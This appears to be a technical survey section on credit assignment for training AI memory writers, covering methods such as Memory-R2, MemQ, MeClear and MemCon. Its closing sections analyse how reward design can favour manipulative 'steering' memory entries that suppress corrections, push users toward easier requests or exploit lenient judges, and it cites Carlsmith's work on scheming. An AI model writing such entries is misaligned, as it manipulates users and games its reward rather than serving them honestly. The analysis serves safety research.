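*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) uses restored stores to train a writer on dialogues of up to 32 sessions. Its team overlaps with that of Memory-R1. A single 7-billion-parameter model extracts facts from each part of a session and then decides whether to insert, update or delete entries. A frozen 120-billion-parameter model answers the questions. The reward is the F1 score of its answers, minus a penalty if the store exceeds a set fraction of the dialogue's length.

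Their method addresses a problem in plain GRPO that the example of Andrew's dogs can illustrate. Suppose he mentions Buddy in session 5 and Scout in session 12, and the writer goes through the whole dialogue four times:

- In rollout A, it fails to save Buddy in session 5, then adds Scout correctly in session 12.
- In rollout B, it saves Buddy, then deletes him when it adds Scout.
- In rollouts C and D, it keeps both dogs.

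Rollouts A and B earn a reward of 0 on the question about the number of dogs, and the other two earn 1. Plain GRPO therefore gives every write in A and B an advantage of −1. This includes the write in session 12 of rollout A, even though it was the best possible write given that the store contained nothing about Buddy by then. GRPO compares rollouts as though they had all faced the same situation, but the writer's earlier choices have given it a different store in each. These differences grow with the number of sessions.

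LoCoMo records where in the dialogue the evidence for each question lies. Yan and colleagues first use these locations to reward the writes in a session only for questions whose evidence comes from that session, although the reader still answers those questions from the store at the end of the dialogue. A question about session 30 then no longer affects the reward for a write in session 5, which removes much of the noise in that reward.

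This rule can also penalize the wrong session. If the writer saves a fact in session 5 and carelessly deletes it in session 20, the reader will get the question about that fact wrong, which lowers the reward for session 5. The deletion doesn't lower the reward for session 20 as long as the reader can still answer the questions about session 20. The prompt that Yan and colleagues use makes such deletions less likely, because it includes an instruction never to lose a fact unless a new one contradicts it. But the reward under this formula does little to train the writer to protect old entries.

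The second change is to run some sessions again. After the 16 complete rollouts, the training program selects each session with a probability of 0.5. For each selected session, it loads the store from one of the rollouts as it stood just before that session, then runs the writer through the session four times from that point. The reader answers the session's questions from each of the four resulting stores, and GRPO compares the four scores.

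If all four attempts at session 12 start from rollout B's store, each starts with Buddy in memory. Attempts that delete him score lower than attempts that keep both dogs, and nothing from session 5 can affect the comparison. If all four start from rollout A's store, each starts without him, so they all fail the question and get zero advantage from it. The writer learns nothing from that question, but training doesn't punish a good write.

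The reruns are scored right after the session, so their scores don't reflect whether an entry survives the rest of the dialogue. For that reason, Yan and colleagues keep the complete rollouts in training and update the model on both the rollouts and the reruns. The reruns add only about an eighth to the number of session runs. Sixteen rollouts of 32 sessions make 512 runs, and four attempts at each of about 16 selected sessions add about 64.

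### Why training started with eight sessions

Yan and colleagues trained the writer on dialogues cut off after 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. Each stage started from the version of the model that scored best on validation data in the previous stage. They compared the full method with plain GRPO and with a writer trained on 32 sessions from the start. The last column of their LoCoMo results gives the percentage of dialogue turns that were needed for the answers but no longer had any record in the store.

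| Training | F1 | Judge score | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 87.10 | 6.72% |
| Plain GRPO | 46.62 | 82.76 | 10.20% |
| No curriculum | 24.12 | 45.99 | 46.50% |

The fairer comparisons raised F1 by 3.05 points over plain GRPO. The size of the gain is uncertain because Yan and colleagues report a standard deviation over three runs for the full method (0.60) but not for plain GRPO. The gain still looks real, because the full method scored higher at each stage of the curriculum and on each type of question.

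Leaving out the curriculum lowered performance by 25.55 points, but that figure should be read with caution because the writer did nearly as well without the curriculum before getting worse. When it trained on 32 sessions from the start, its validation F1 rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, and the share of missing evidence went from under 10 percent to over 70 percent. With the curriculum and the same amount of computation, validation F1 settled at about 0.50.

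Yan and colleagues explain the collapse by early mistakes that spread through later sessions and corrupt the store. They may be right, but the writer had already learned most of what it needed before it got worse. A model saved at its peak would have been only about 0.03 behind on validation. The experiment is good evidence that training on long dialogues from the start can be unstable, but weaker evidence that a writer can't learn much that way.

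The writer did seem to learn something from longer dialogues. As dialogues grew from 8 to 16 to 32 sessions, judge scores kept rising on questions about time and on questions that combine several facts, where answers are most likely to depend on entries from different sessions. Scores on the other question types stayed about level.

With a trained 7-billion-parameter reader, the new system reached an F1 of 50.60, compared with 43.14 for Memory-R1 on the same base model. Better credit assignment probably explains only part of that difference. Yan and colleagues also trained the new writer on 328 questions (more than twice as many as before), split LoCoMo differently, and changed how the writer works through a session. When one role did both extracting and editing, the system scored 39.14, so the design of the pipeline mattered more than the reruns.

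### Passing credit along a chain of entries

One memory entry can lead to another. For example, a coding agent might use an old note to fix a bug, write a new note about the fix, and use the new note a month later. Reruns, which compare different ways of handling the same session, don't trace these chains. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) passes credit back along them.

The system leaves the language model's weights unchanged. For each task, a search program finds memory entries that are similar enough and ranks them by a mix of similarity and value, a number stored with each entry. The model attempts the task with the top-ranked entries in its input. It then writes a new entry, usually a script of three to five steps, or a reflection if the attempt failed. The system records the entries that were in the model's input as parents of the new entry, and sets the new entry's starting value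 to the average of its parents' values.

After a task with reward R, the system computes an error for each entry m that the model received:

δ = R + γQ(new entry) − Q(m),

where Q is an entry's value. This is the bootstrapping rule again, except that the new entry takes the place of the next situation. The system then adds αδ to the value of m, where α is the step size, and adds a smaller amount to the entries from which m descends. An ancestor d links further back gets

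α(γλ)^d δ,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly credit fades along the chain.

Suppose the model used entry A in a task that led to entry B, and used B in a task that led to entry C. It now receives C for a new task, succeeds with a reward of 1, and writes entry D. Let all three older entries have a value of 0.5, so that D also starts at 0.5. Liao and colleagues use γ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.3 on one of their benchmarks. The error for C is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.75, and γλ is 0.4. If no limit on the size of updates applies, the values change as follows:

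- C rises by 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, to 0.725.
- B, one link back, rises by 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.09, to 0.59.
- A, two links back, rises by 0.16 × 0.225 = 0.036, to 0.536.

MemRL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, corresponds to γ = 0. With that setting, the error for C would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so C would rise by 0.15. A and B would get no credit unless the model had also received them for the same task.

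Credit shrinks with each link, regardless of elapsed time. A year-old entry gets full credit if the model receives it for today's task, and even an entry written this morning may be four links back. Liao and colleagues stop at four links, where credit in this example is multiplied by 0.4⁴, or about 0.03.

Unlike γ, λ doesn't affect the final values when the system repeatedly updates on all of a fixed set of recorded tasks, as Liao and colleagues prove. Suppose that in the same chain, the tasks that produced B and C have rewards of 0, the last task has a reward of 1, and D's value is held at 0. The values settle at 1 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for A, whether λ is 0 or 0.8. With λ = 0, value still moves back through the chain because the target for B includes the value of C, but reaching the final values takes more updates. In use, new tasks keep arriving and the system limits the size of each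 update, so λ can affect the values at any given time.

A link records only that the model had an entry in its input when it did the task, so an irrelevant entry that the search program returned gets credit alongside the useful ones. Finding out whether an entry contributed would require running the task again without it.

Liao and colleagues also assume that future tasks don't depend on what the agent does. This holds for benchmark problems in shuffled order and may hold for requests from unrelated users. It fails when a coding agent is asked to fix a bug it introduced earlier, or when a user asks different questions because of an earlier answer. In those cases, a memory entry can affect how the agent performs on later tasks and also which tasks arrive, but the model behind the method leaves out the second effect.

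On five benchmarks for programming, tool use and similar work, MemQ solved an average of 56.2 percent of new tasks, compared with 53.2 percent for MemRL and 48.5 percent for the model without memory. On each of three sets of multiple-choice questions, it led the strongest alternative by less than one percentage point. Liao and colleagues suggest such questions give the model less opportunity to reuse a procedure.

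It is less clear how much of the gain comes from passing credit to ancestors. Setting λ to 0 lowered the success rate on new programming problems by 8.57 points, and setting γ to 0 lowered it by 5.72. But that test has only 35 problems, so the differences amount to three problems and two problems, respectively. It is also odd that setting γ to 0 lowered the success rate less, because it removes the bootstrapping as well as the credit for ancestors. The same order appeared on the other two benchmarks, though with smaller gaps. Credit for ancestors may be most useful when it offsets errors in the bootstrapped values, or the differences may be mostly noise.

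The values predict success. On a benchmark of office workflows, the model solved 16.7 percent of tasks when the top entry's value was in the lowest range and 91.5 percent when it was between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since an entry that comes up mostly in easy tasks will get a high value even if it helps little.

For training a model to write better memories, MemQ's main limitation is that it doesn't change how the model writes. It learns which entries to retrieve, but the same frozen model keeps writing new ones, and the system never deletes any. A developer could use MemQ's values to decide which writes to reward in later training, but Liao and colleagues don't test that.

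### Dividing credit within a task or a pipeline

Other methods also break up the final reward, though over shorter spans. *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that works on one long task and replaces its history with a fresh summary at every step. It scores each summary based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer given only the question and that summary. Summaries that make the correct answer more probable than others in the group do get an advantage in addition to the one the whole attempt earns for its final answer.

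If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 given one summary and 0.2 given another, training can favor the first summary before either attempt ends. MemPO improved F1 by 7.1 points over the best earlier method in its comparison. But its agent sees the question throughout the task, and its memory lasts only until the task ends. The probability of the correct answer could also be a useful score for notes that outlast a session, if the training program has access to the later questions and hides them from the writer.

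*Mem-T* (Yue et al., 2026) arranges memory operations in a tree. It passes the final reward back through the branches to score each step, and uses hindsight to credit writes as well as searches. Like Memory-R2, it replaces one delayed reward with scores for individual operations.

*Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree to divide credit between three roles. A builder extracts facts, a summariser condenses them, and a responder answers the question. The method samples several summaries for each set of facts, and several answers for each summary. Suppose one set of facts leads to two summaries, and each summary leads to two answers. If both answers from the first summary are right but only one from the second is, the summaries score 1 and 0.5, and the set of facts scores their average, 0.75. This averaging makes the builder's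 score depend less on any single answer.

With Qwen models, this raised accuracy on PersonaMem, a benchmark of long user histories, to 0.69–0.75, from 0.60–0.64 with one shared reward. Mao and colleagues describe the length term in the builder's score as a penalty for long notes, but their formula adds the term, which would reward longer notes, so it is worth checking before reproducing the method.

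The tree spreads credit across roles but not across time. In training, each question comes with only the one session that contains its evidence, so the builder never has to keep an entry intact through later sessions. The trained system still scored 0.71 on histories of 60 sessions, the longest in the benchmark. For questions of this kind, a writer can apparently learn to take notes that are useful many sessions later without being trained on reward carried back from later sessions.

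## Measuring what a single entry contributed

Suppose a reader receives five entries, one of which records that Andrew has two dogs, and correctly answers a question about them. The entry deserves credit only if the reader would have done worse without it. To find out, we can hide the entry, ask the question again and compare the answers. MemQ's entry values do not show whether hiding an entry would make the answer worse.

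Let M be the set of entries the reader receives, K their number, and v(S) the probability that the reader succeeds when it receives only the entries in a subset S. The *leave-one-out value* of entry i is the drop in success when we remove that entry and keep all the others:

dᵢ = v(M) − v(M without i).

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also takes smaller sets of entries into account:

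φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i. This is an average over orderings. We hand the entries to the reader one at a time in a random order and note how much success changes when i arrives. The factorials give the probability that exactly the entries in S arrive before i.

### Two entries that say the same thing

Suppose entries A and B both record Andrew's two dogs. The reader succeeds with probability 0.4 if it receives neither entry and 0.8 if it receives either or both.

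If we remove A, the reader still has B, so success stays at 0.8 and A's leave-one-out value is 0. The same is true of B. The Shapley value averages each entry's contribution over the two orders in which the entries can be added. In either order, the first entry raises success by 0.4 and the second adds nothing, so each entry's Shapley value is 0.2.

A program that deleted every entry with a leave-one-out value of 0 would delete both copies, and success would fall to 0.4. Shapley values avoid this mistake because they always add up to the difference between having all the entries and having none, which is 0.4 here. Each copy's value of 0.2 is its share of the credit, not the effect of deleting it. Deleting one copy would not lower success at all, while deleting both would lower it by 0.4.

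Sharing credit equally between redundant entries may be the wrong choice for training a writer. If the writer saved A in session 5 and saved the same information again as B in session 9, the first write raised success by 0.4 and the second added nothing. A reward equal to the Shapley value would still give the second write 0.2.

### Finding entries that mislead the reader

Harmful duplicates cause the same problem. If two entries contain the same false claim and either one is enough to lower success by Δ, removing only one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0 but a Shapley value of −Δ/2. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to find entries that spoil an answer.

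The program retrieves five entries for a question and keeps that set fixed. The reader answers from different subsets of these entries, drawn from 16 random orderings, and the program averages each entry's effect. Entries that score below −0.05 become candidates for hiding. The program then tries hiding the worst candidate, the worst two, and so on. It chooses the set that gives the largest improvement, or the smallest such set if several tie, provided the reader then answers correctly. It hides these entries for this question only, because an entry that misleads the reader here may be useful for another question.

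Sampling saves little computation at this size. Five entries have only 32 subsets, and 16 random orderings visit about 28 of them on average, so computing exact Shapley values would take hardly more. Sampling would matter for a reader that receives 60 entries, as the one in Memory-R1 does.

To test their method, Yang and colleagues added false entries to the memory stores of LoCoMo dialogues and kept 745 cases in which the additions reliably made the reader fail. Their method restored a correct answer in 82.3 percent of cases (they also give 80.5 percent in one place), compared with 56.8 percent for leave-one-out. With a single false entry, the two methods were close, at 89.6 percent for theirs and 87.2 percent for leave-one-out. When two false entries made each other redundant, their method restored a correct answer in 68.4 percent of cases and leave-one-out in 6.3 percent.

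Nearly all of the advantage therefore comes from redundant pairs. Yang and colleagues accepted a pair as redundant only if either false entry alone still made the reader fail, so removing just one could not help. The 6.3 percent result is therefore expected, and it doesn't show how often such pairs occur in stores that nobody has tampered with. Using the Shapley formula also seems to matter less than testing many subsets. ContextCite, an older method that fits a simple model to the effects of random removals, restored 81.5 percent of answers, which is within the margin of error of the Shapley result.

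Shapley values can also miss a harmful entry that has copies, because the copies split the effect between them. If five copies of a false claim together lower success by 0.2, each has a value of −0.04, which does not reach the threshold of −0.05.

### How far ahead the comparison looks

In these examples, one question decides whether an entry helped. An agent that takes many actions may benefit from an entry only much later, so we also have to decide when to stop counting. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, make this choice explicit. They define the credit of an entry at a given moment as

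Δᵢ(S) = V_H(S with i) − V_H(S),

where V_H is the expected reward over the next H steps. Both runs start from the same state of the environment, use the same model, and differ only in whether the model's input contains entry i when it chooses its next action. To measure the credit, we add up the differences in reward step by step:

(r₀ with i − r₀ without i) + γ(r₁ with i − r₁ without i) + … , up to step H − 1.

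Suppose an entry says which cupboard holds a mug. Because of the entry, the agent walks to that cupboard and finishes the task four steps later, earning a reward of 1 that it would otherwise have missed. With a horizon of H = 1, the entry's credit is 0, because walking to the cupboard earns no reward. With H = 5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its credit is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An entry that lowers the agent's reward slightly at first and raises it a lot later can be harmful at a short horizon and useful at a longer one. If a developer used such credits to train a memory writer, the choice of H would help determine how late a benefit could come and still count toward the writer's reward.

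The definition allows any horizon, but Guo and colleagues used H = 1 when measuring in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. An action scored 1 if it completed the task, −1 if it was impossible or repeated an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise. Including the entry made no difference in 86.9 percent of 1,041 comparisons on 45 tasks.

Guo and colleagues conclude that few memories matter to any given decision. They may be right, but their measurements would produce many zeros even if more memories mattered. The one-step score misses entries like the one about the mug. Their main statistics also come from removing one entry while keeping all the other candidates, so duplicates can hide each other's effects. A more robust finding is that an entry's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its measured credit (−0.011), so a search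 program's ranking is a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

Replaying every decision would take too much computation in use, so a small trained program predicts the credits instead. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.220 with the measured credits on unseen tasks, but the agent completed 86.57 percent of 134 new tasks when this program chose the entries. It completed 65.67 percent with BM25 and 82.84 percent with MemArbiter, which chooses entries by fixed rules. Repeated runs of the same method varied by up to three points, so the lead of five tasks over MemArbiter could be partly chance, but the lead over BM25 is too large to be explained by that variation. The entries came from earlier steps of the same task, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would judge the value of notes from earlier sessions.

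### Separating an entry's effect from the circumstances

An entry can look valuable because the model happened to receive it when the task was easy. Investing is an extreme case, since a rising market makes almost any decision look good. In *MemTrial*, Wu, Cai and Wang (2026) built a portfolio agent that saves lessons from earlier decisions and retrieves four of them for each new decision. When they scored each lesson by the average result of the drafts that used it, the scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the market and were almost unrelated to what the lessons changed.

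MemTrial drafts every decision eight times: once with no lessons, once with each of the six possible pairs of the four lessons, and once with all four. Each lesson appears in four drafts, and its contribution is the average result of those drafts minus the average result of the other four. All eight drafts face the same market, so gains or losses common to all of them cancel out.

The same design works on the duplicate entries about Andrew's dogs. Let A and B be the duplicates and C and D be irrelevant entries. The four drafts with A all succeed with probability 0.8. Of the four without A, the two that contain B succeed with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.4, so their average is 0.6. A therefore contributes 0.2. The average is 0.7 both with and without C, so C contributes 0.

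These contributions estimate *Banzhaf values*, which give equal weight to every subset of the other entries. For two duplicates, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same. For three duplicates with the same total effect of 0.4, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.1 and a Shapley value of about 0.13, so Banzhaf values don't always add up to the total. Testing eight subsets instead of all 16 makes the estimates somewhat noisier, because an effect that needs three entries together gets mixed into the value of the fourth.

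Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that used real prices and planted lessons of known quality. With moderately influential lessons and ten simulated years of monthly decisions, the estimated values correlated with true quality at 0.81, compared with 0.08 when lessons were scored by results alone. This is strong evidence that comparing drafts of the same decision can identify useful entries when they exist.

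On real benchmarks, the measured values were of little use. MemTrial acts on them only after they have predicted contributions on later dates, and on two benchmarks, PortBench and InvestorBench, this happened for at most 0.6 percent of decisions. On InvestorBench, the lessons detectably affected results on about 85 percent of days, but what helped on earlier days didn't predict what would help next. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown gains from memory on real markets. A fact about a user's dogs should keep its value longer than a lesson about last month's share prices, but training a memory writer on measured contributions still relies on past usefulness carrying over.

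The method takes eight model calls where an ordinary agent needs one, and costs about five US cents per decision on PortBench. It also relies on recorded prices, which let Wu and colleagues calculate what an unused draft would have earned, as long as the agent's trades are too small to move the market. An assistant has no such record of how a user would have responded to an answer it never sent.

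### What a retrieval log leaves open

A memory system can avoid extra runs by logging which entries it retrieved each time and whether the task succeeded. Behnam (2026) shows in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if the system always retrieves exactly k entries, the log doesn't determine the value of any single entry, however long it grows.

In the simplest case, expected success equals a baseline, the success rate without any entries, plus the sum of the retrieved entries' values. Because every episode retrieves k entries, raising every entry's value by s and lowering the baseline by k × s leaves every prediction unchanged. The new values fit the log exactly as well as the old ones, and collecting more episodes with k entries each can't determine which are correct.

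Behnam illustrates this with four entries and a log in which each of the six possible pairs comes up once. Six results might seem enough to work out four values and a baseline. But here are two explanations, with illustrative numbers, that predict the same results:

| Explanation | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

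Both explanations predict a success rate of 0.7 for A with B, 0.6 for A with C, 0.5 for A with D and for B with C, 0.4 for B with D, and 0.3 for C with D. Under the first, D is harmful and we should delete it, but under the second, D is harmless and C, which looked useless, helps.

Retrieving different numbers of entries resolves the ambiguity. Behnam adds one episode that retrieves a single entry and one that retrieves three. When only A is retrieved, the first explanation predicts 0.6 and the second 0.5. When A, B and C are all retrieved, they predict 0.7 and 0.8. The log now determines all four values, apart from noise in the results.

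Even the original log of pairs determines the differences in value between entries. A is worth 0.1 more than B under both explanations, so the log can show that A is better but not whether either is worth keeping. Behnam applies the theorem to trained systems such as Memory-R1, and it does limit what anyone can learn about single entries from those systems' retrieval logs. But GRPO trains a writer by comparing different writes, so the writer can learn that one write is better than another without a known baseline.

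### Changing retrieval to make values measurable

Behnam checked 14 benchmarks, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, in 55 combinations of benchmark and retrieval size. The logs were not enough to determine any entry's value in any of them. The theorem already implies this for any fixed retrieval size, and Behnam chose most of the sizes, so the check illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The check also shows a second obstacle, which is that most of these benchmarks give each question or document its own store. In HotpotQA, for example, each question comes with about ten paragraphs of its own. If we ask a question only once, the result can determine the value of at most one of its paragraphs, even if the retrieval size varies.

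Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, uses one store for all questions and retrieves three, five or eight entries each time, choosing the number at random. It fills about 40 percent of the places with whichever of the 20 best matches it has retrieved least often. On HotpotQA with a shared store, LEDGER raised the share of entries whose value could be determined from 0.001 to 0.797, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points (95 percent interval, 0.9 to 4.2).

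The comparison method, which scored 0.001, also varied the number of entries, but it failed because its larger sets for a question always contained the smaller ones, so the best matches never appeared separately. Entries that always appear together cause a similar problem, since at best only their total value can be determined from the log. LEDGER treats such entries as one unit.

The 2.6 points understate the accuracy lost to the change, because both methods compared already used a shared store. On LongMemEval, moving from separate stores to a shared one lowered accuracy by 15.7 points. Reaching 0.797 took 24 passes through the same 300 questions, far more repetition than real users are likely to provide. On two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER determined only 0.321 of the values, compared with 0.193 for ordinary retrieval with varying sizes. Across all of LoCoMo, though, it raised accuracy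 by 2.7 points.

Behnam assumes that expected success depends only on the question and the set of retrieved entries. The figures for determined values also require the entries' effects to add up. Duplicates break this second assumption. If the baseline success probability is 0.4 and each of two duplicates alone adds 0.4, adding their effects would give a probability of 1.2. The theorem about fixed retrieval sizes still holds when entries interact, but allowing for interactions can only reduce the share of values that LEDGER determines.

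A determined value is also not necessarily a causal effect. As Zhang's proof showed, an entry that the program retrieves mainly for hard questions can look harmful in the logs even if it always helps. Behnam acknowledges that values from real logs describe associations. Behnam's work is a recent preprint, so its measurements deserve some caution, but the central theorem is simple enough to check by hand.

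### What running the task again can settle

Running the same question with and without an entry avoids both problems. We choose which sets of entries to test, so we can include the empty set and measure the baseline directly. The question is equally difficult in both runs, so we can't mistake its difficulty for an effect of the entry. In the four-entry example, running the question with no entries would be enough to show which explanation is right.

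The runs still have to be repeated because the reader's behavior is random. By the formula in the discussion of sample sizes, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 32 runs with the entry and 32 without it if outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4. Guo and colleagues ran each pair only once, which is acceptable for training a predictor on many examples but gives little evidence about any particular entry.

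We also have to decide what "without this entry" means. Suppose a coding agent saved a note about a bug in March, used it to write a longer guide in April, and answers a question from the guide in May. If we hide the March note when the question comes, the answer doesn't change, because the guide contains the same information. If we instead go back to March, prevent the write and rerun everything since, the agent may never write the guide. Rerunning is closer to what a reward for memory writes should measure, because it measures what the write contributed, whereas hiding the note only measures whether the agent still needs it in May.

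The second comparison takes more work with every session in between, and it is impossible with live users. A partial substitute is to hide a retrieved entry at random in a small share of live sessions. Over many sessions, this gives a fair estimate of the effect of hiding the entry, though it makes some answers worse. It can't undo the effects the entry has already had.

### Accurate credit for bad influence

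All of these methods measure how much an entry changes an outcome, and a manipulative entry can change it a great deal. Suppose the outcome is user ratings, and the earlier entry "this user dislikes being corrected" raises the share of good ratings from 0.6 to 0.8 by stopping the AI system from pointing out mistakes. The entry's leave-one-out value is correctly 0.2, but an entry that raised ratings by the same amount by accurately recording the user's project would get the same value.

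More precise attribution can make this problem worse. When thirty writes share one reward, training reinforces the manipulative write slowly because its effect is mostly lost among the others. If each write is instead rewarded for its own measured contribution, the writer receives the full 0.2 for that entry and learns to produce more like it. MeClear wouldn't remove the entry, since it targets only entries that lower the score.

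Scoring answers for correctness, as Yang and colleagues do, removes the incentive to flatter users, but the writer can still benefit from weaknesses in the marking. An entry that tells the reader to list every plausible answer might raise the score from a lenient judge without giving the reader any information. The measurement of its contribution would again be accurate. To recognise a steering entry, one that works by directing the reader's behaviour, we have to find out how it produced its effect as well as how large that effect was.

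## Working out how many sessions ahead a setup rewards

How an entry works also affects when it helps. A record of a fact can help whenever the fact comes up, while an instruction that changes how a user behaves may make sessions worse at first and better later. The reward span can therefore affect which of the two training favours.

### Two entries under different spans

Suppose Andrew uses an AI assistant for his paperwork, and the outcome reward for a session is the share of his tasks that the assistant completes. After today's session, the writer can save one of two entries, with these illustrative effects:

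- The faithful entry records which forms Andrew has already filed. It adds 0.10 to success in each of the next three sessions and then goes out of date.
- The steering entry tells the reader to encourage Andrew to bring short, simple requests. It lowers success by 0.05 in the next session, because the reader puts off part of a hard request. Andrew then begins to ask for easier things, so success rises by 0.15 in the second session and by 0.30 in the third.

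| Sessions that count toward the reward | Faithful entry | Steering entry |
|---|---|---|
| Next session only | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Next two, no discount | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Next three, no discount | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Next three, γ = 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Next three, γ = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Training favours the faithful entry if the span is one or two sessions, and the steering entry if it is three sessions without a discount. With a three-session span, the preference also depends on the discount factor γ. If the next session counts in full and each later one counts γ times as much as the one before, the steering entry earns more when

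−0.05 + 0.15γ + 0.30γ² > 0.10 + 0.10γ + 0.10γ².

This simplifies to 4γ² + γ > 3, so the preference flips at γ = 0.75, where both entries' totals are about 0.23. Some setups also multiply the next session's result by γ, which shrinks both totals by the same factor and leaves the flip at 0.75.

A short span rewards entries that raise success soon, whether or not they are honest. Under a one-session span, a steering entry that raised success by 0.20 immediately would score higher than the faithful entry. An accurate note about a tax deadline eleven months away might get no reward under any span in the table.

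The longer span also makes it harder to identify which entry gets the higher reward. Suppose each session's result has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the sessions are independent. The earlier formula then gives about 57 samples of each entry for the one-session difference of 0.15 to equal two standard errors. The three-session difference is only 0.10, and the sum of three results has three times the variance, so the same comparison takes 384 samples of each entry.

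### Tracing a write's reward

To find the reward span, we can start from the advantage that the code attaches to a write and trace it back to the questions or tasks behind it. The objective stated in a paper is a less reliable guide, because the code may optimise an approximation. There are four things to check:

1. Which later results, real or simulated, enter the reward? Each term of the reward needs its own answer.
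2. How much does each result count, and what does one step of the discount stand for?
3. Does a value estimate stand in for results after the rollout ends?
4. Does the store carry over into the next training episode?

The terms of one reward can cover different spans. In Wang and colleagues' reward for Mem-α, a write made after the first of ten chunks gets full credit from the correctness term for answers given nine chunks later. The scores for tool use and valid content cover only the current chunk.

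Memory-R2 tests each session's writes with that session's questions at the end of the dialogue. In the last stage of training, which uses 32 sessions, a write from the first session must therefore remain useful through 31 more. The average over all sessions is 15.5, up from 3.5 in the first stage, which uses eight. The length penalty, by contrast, is based on the whole final store and is the same for every session, so a long-winded entry from session 5 can also lower the reward for writes in session 30.

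### What one step of a discount stands for

A discount factor close to 1 suggests a long span only if each step is a session. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system with much shorter steps. Their controller, MemCon, leaves the language model frozen and learns which of nine memory operations to use in each situation. Most of these retrieve entries in different ways, and the others insert a plan that worked before, merge entries, delete entries or do nothing. The controller keeps a table that scores each operation in each situation, so choosing one takes no extra call to the language model.

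At the end of a task, MemCon computes a reward of 1 for success or −0.5 for failure, plus up to 0.3 for finishing early. If the agent succeeds after 12 of its 30 allowed steps, 60% of the steps are unused, so the reward is 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.18. The last memory decision in the task gets the full reward, and each earlier decision gets γ times as much as the one after it. With γ = 0.9 and 12 decisions, the first gets 0.9¹¹ × 1.18, or about 0.37.

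In MemCon, Jiang and colleagues use discount factors from 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the language model. Applied across tasks or sessions, factors like these would credit a decision for much later benefits, but MemCon applies them to memory decisions within a task, and credit stops when the task ends. Merging entries may mainly help later tasks, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the update never credits the decision to merge for that benefit.

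### When credit outlasts the rollout

A value estimate can extend the reward span beyond the last session that training runs. Suppose each rollout stops after the next session, and the training program adds an estimate of the success still to come. If the estimate is accurate and there is no discount, it adds 0.45 for the steering entry and 0.20 for the faithful one. The totals are then 0.40 and 0.30, the same as if training had run all three sessions.

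The value estimate's effect on the span depends on how the program uses it. If the program only subtracts a prediction made before the write, the span stays the same, because the same number is subtracted for every possible write. If it adds a prediction made from the store after the write, the span grows. We also have to check whether the code treats the end of a rollout as the end of all reward or as an interruption, because it usually adds a value estimate only after an interruption.

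A different problem arises when the memory store carries over between training episodes and old entries affect the scores of new writes. In GRPO, this mostly adds noise, because the old entries raise or lower the score of whatever the writer writes next and so, on average, don't favour one write over another.

Carrying the store over is less safe with a learner that keeps one running average for each kind of action, regardless of what the store contains. Suppose such a learner saves a steering entry, like the one about short requests, in each of many consecutive sessions. The next session then reflects the combined effects of entries from one, two and three sessions earlier, so success changes by −0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.40. After a long series of faithful entries, the change is 0.30. The average for steering entries therefore ends up higher, even though each update uses only one session's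 result. If the learner chose between the two at random each time, the old entries would affect both averages equally and the faithful entry would have the higher average.

MemCon keeps running averages of this kind, and its table distinguishes stores only by their size and whether they contain a usable plan. This may help explain its results when Jiang and colleagues ran it on a stream of 400 tasks. In the first 100 tasks, the full controller's success rate was one percentage point lower than that of a version that couldn't merge or delete entries. In the last 100, it was eight points higher. Between those two periods, the share of decisions to merge or delete rose from 3.2 percent to 14.6 percent, although the controller never received explicit credit for benefits to later tasks.

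There are other possible explanations. Merging entries may improve retrieval later in the same task, which the controller does get credit for, and a larger store gives the controller more to merge. Jiang and colleagues also tried giving explicit credit for up to five tasks ahead, with a discount of 0.8. Success over the whole stream was 57.3 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the ordinary controller, a difference of two tasks in 400, which is too small to show that the longer span helped.

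### The incentivized episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith introduced the term *incentivized episode* for the span over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. He distinguishes it from the intuitive episode, which is what developers would naturally call an episode, such as one game or one conversation. For a memory write, the reward span is the number of sessions the incentivized episode extends after the write.

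The incentivized episode can be longer or shorter than what developers call an episode. If the code's episode is one session long but a value estimate includes effects from the second and third sessions, training pressures the writer over all three. The incentivized episode is shorter when a rollout covers several sessions but each write gets credit only for the next. So you can't tell from "we train on single-session episodes" alone whether the objective is myopic.

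### A late question is not the same as a chance to change events

A setup can include questions about the distant past and still have a short reward span. In Memory-R1's single-write procedure, the question may be about something a speaker said a year earlier in the dialogue, but the writer's reward still spans only one step because it makes no further decisions before receiving it.

Mem-α and Memory-R2 place many chunks or sessions between a write and the answer, but their texts are recorded in advance, so saving the entry about short requests can't change Andrew's later remarks. The gains of 0.15 and 0.30 can't occur in this training because they came from a change in his behaviour. The long span mostly rewards entries that survive later edits and that the search program can still find.

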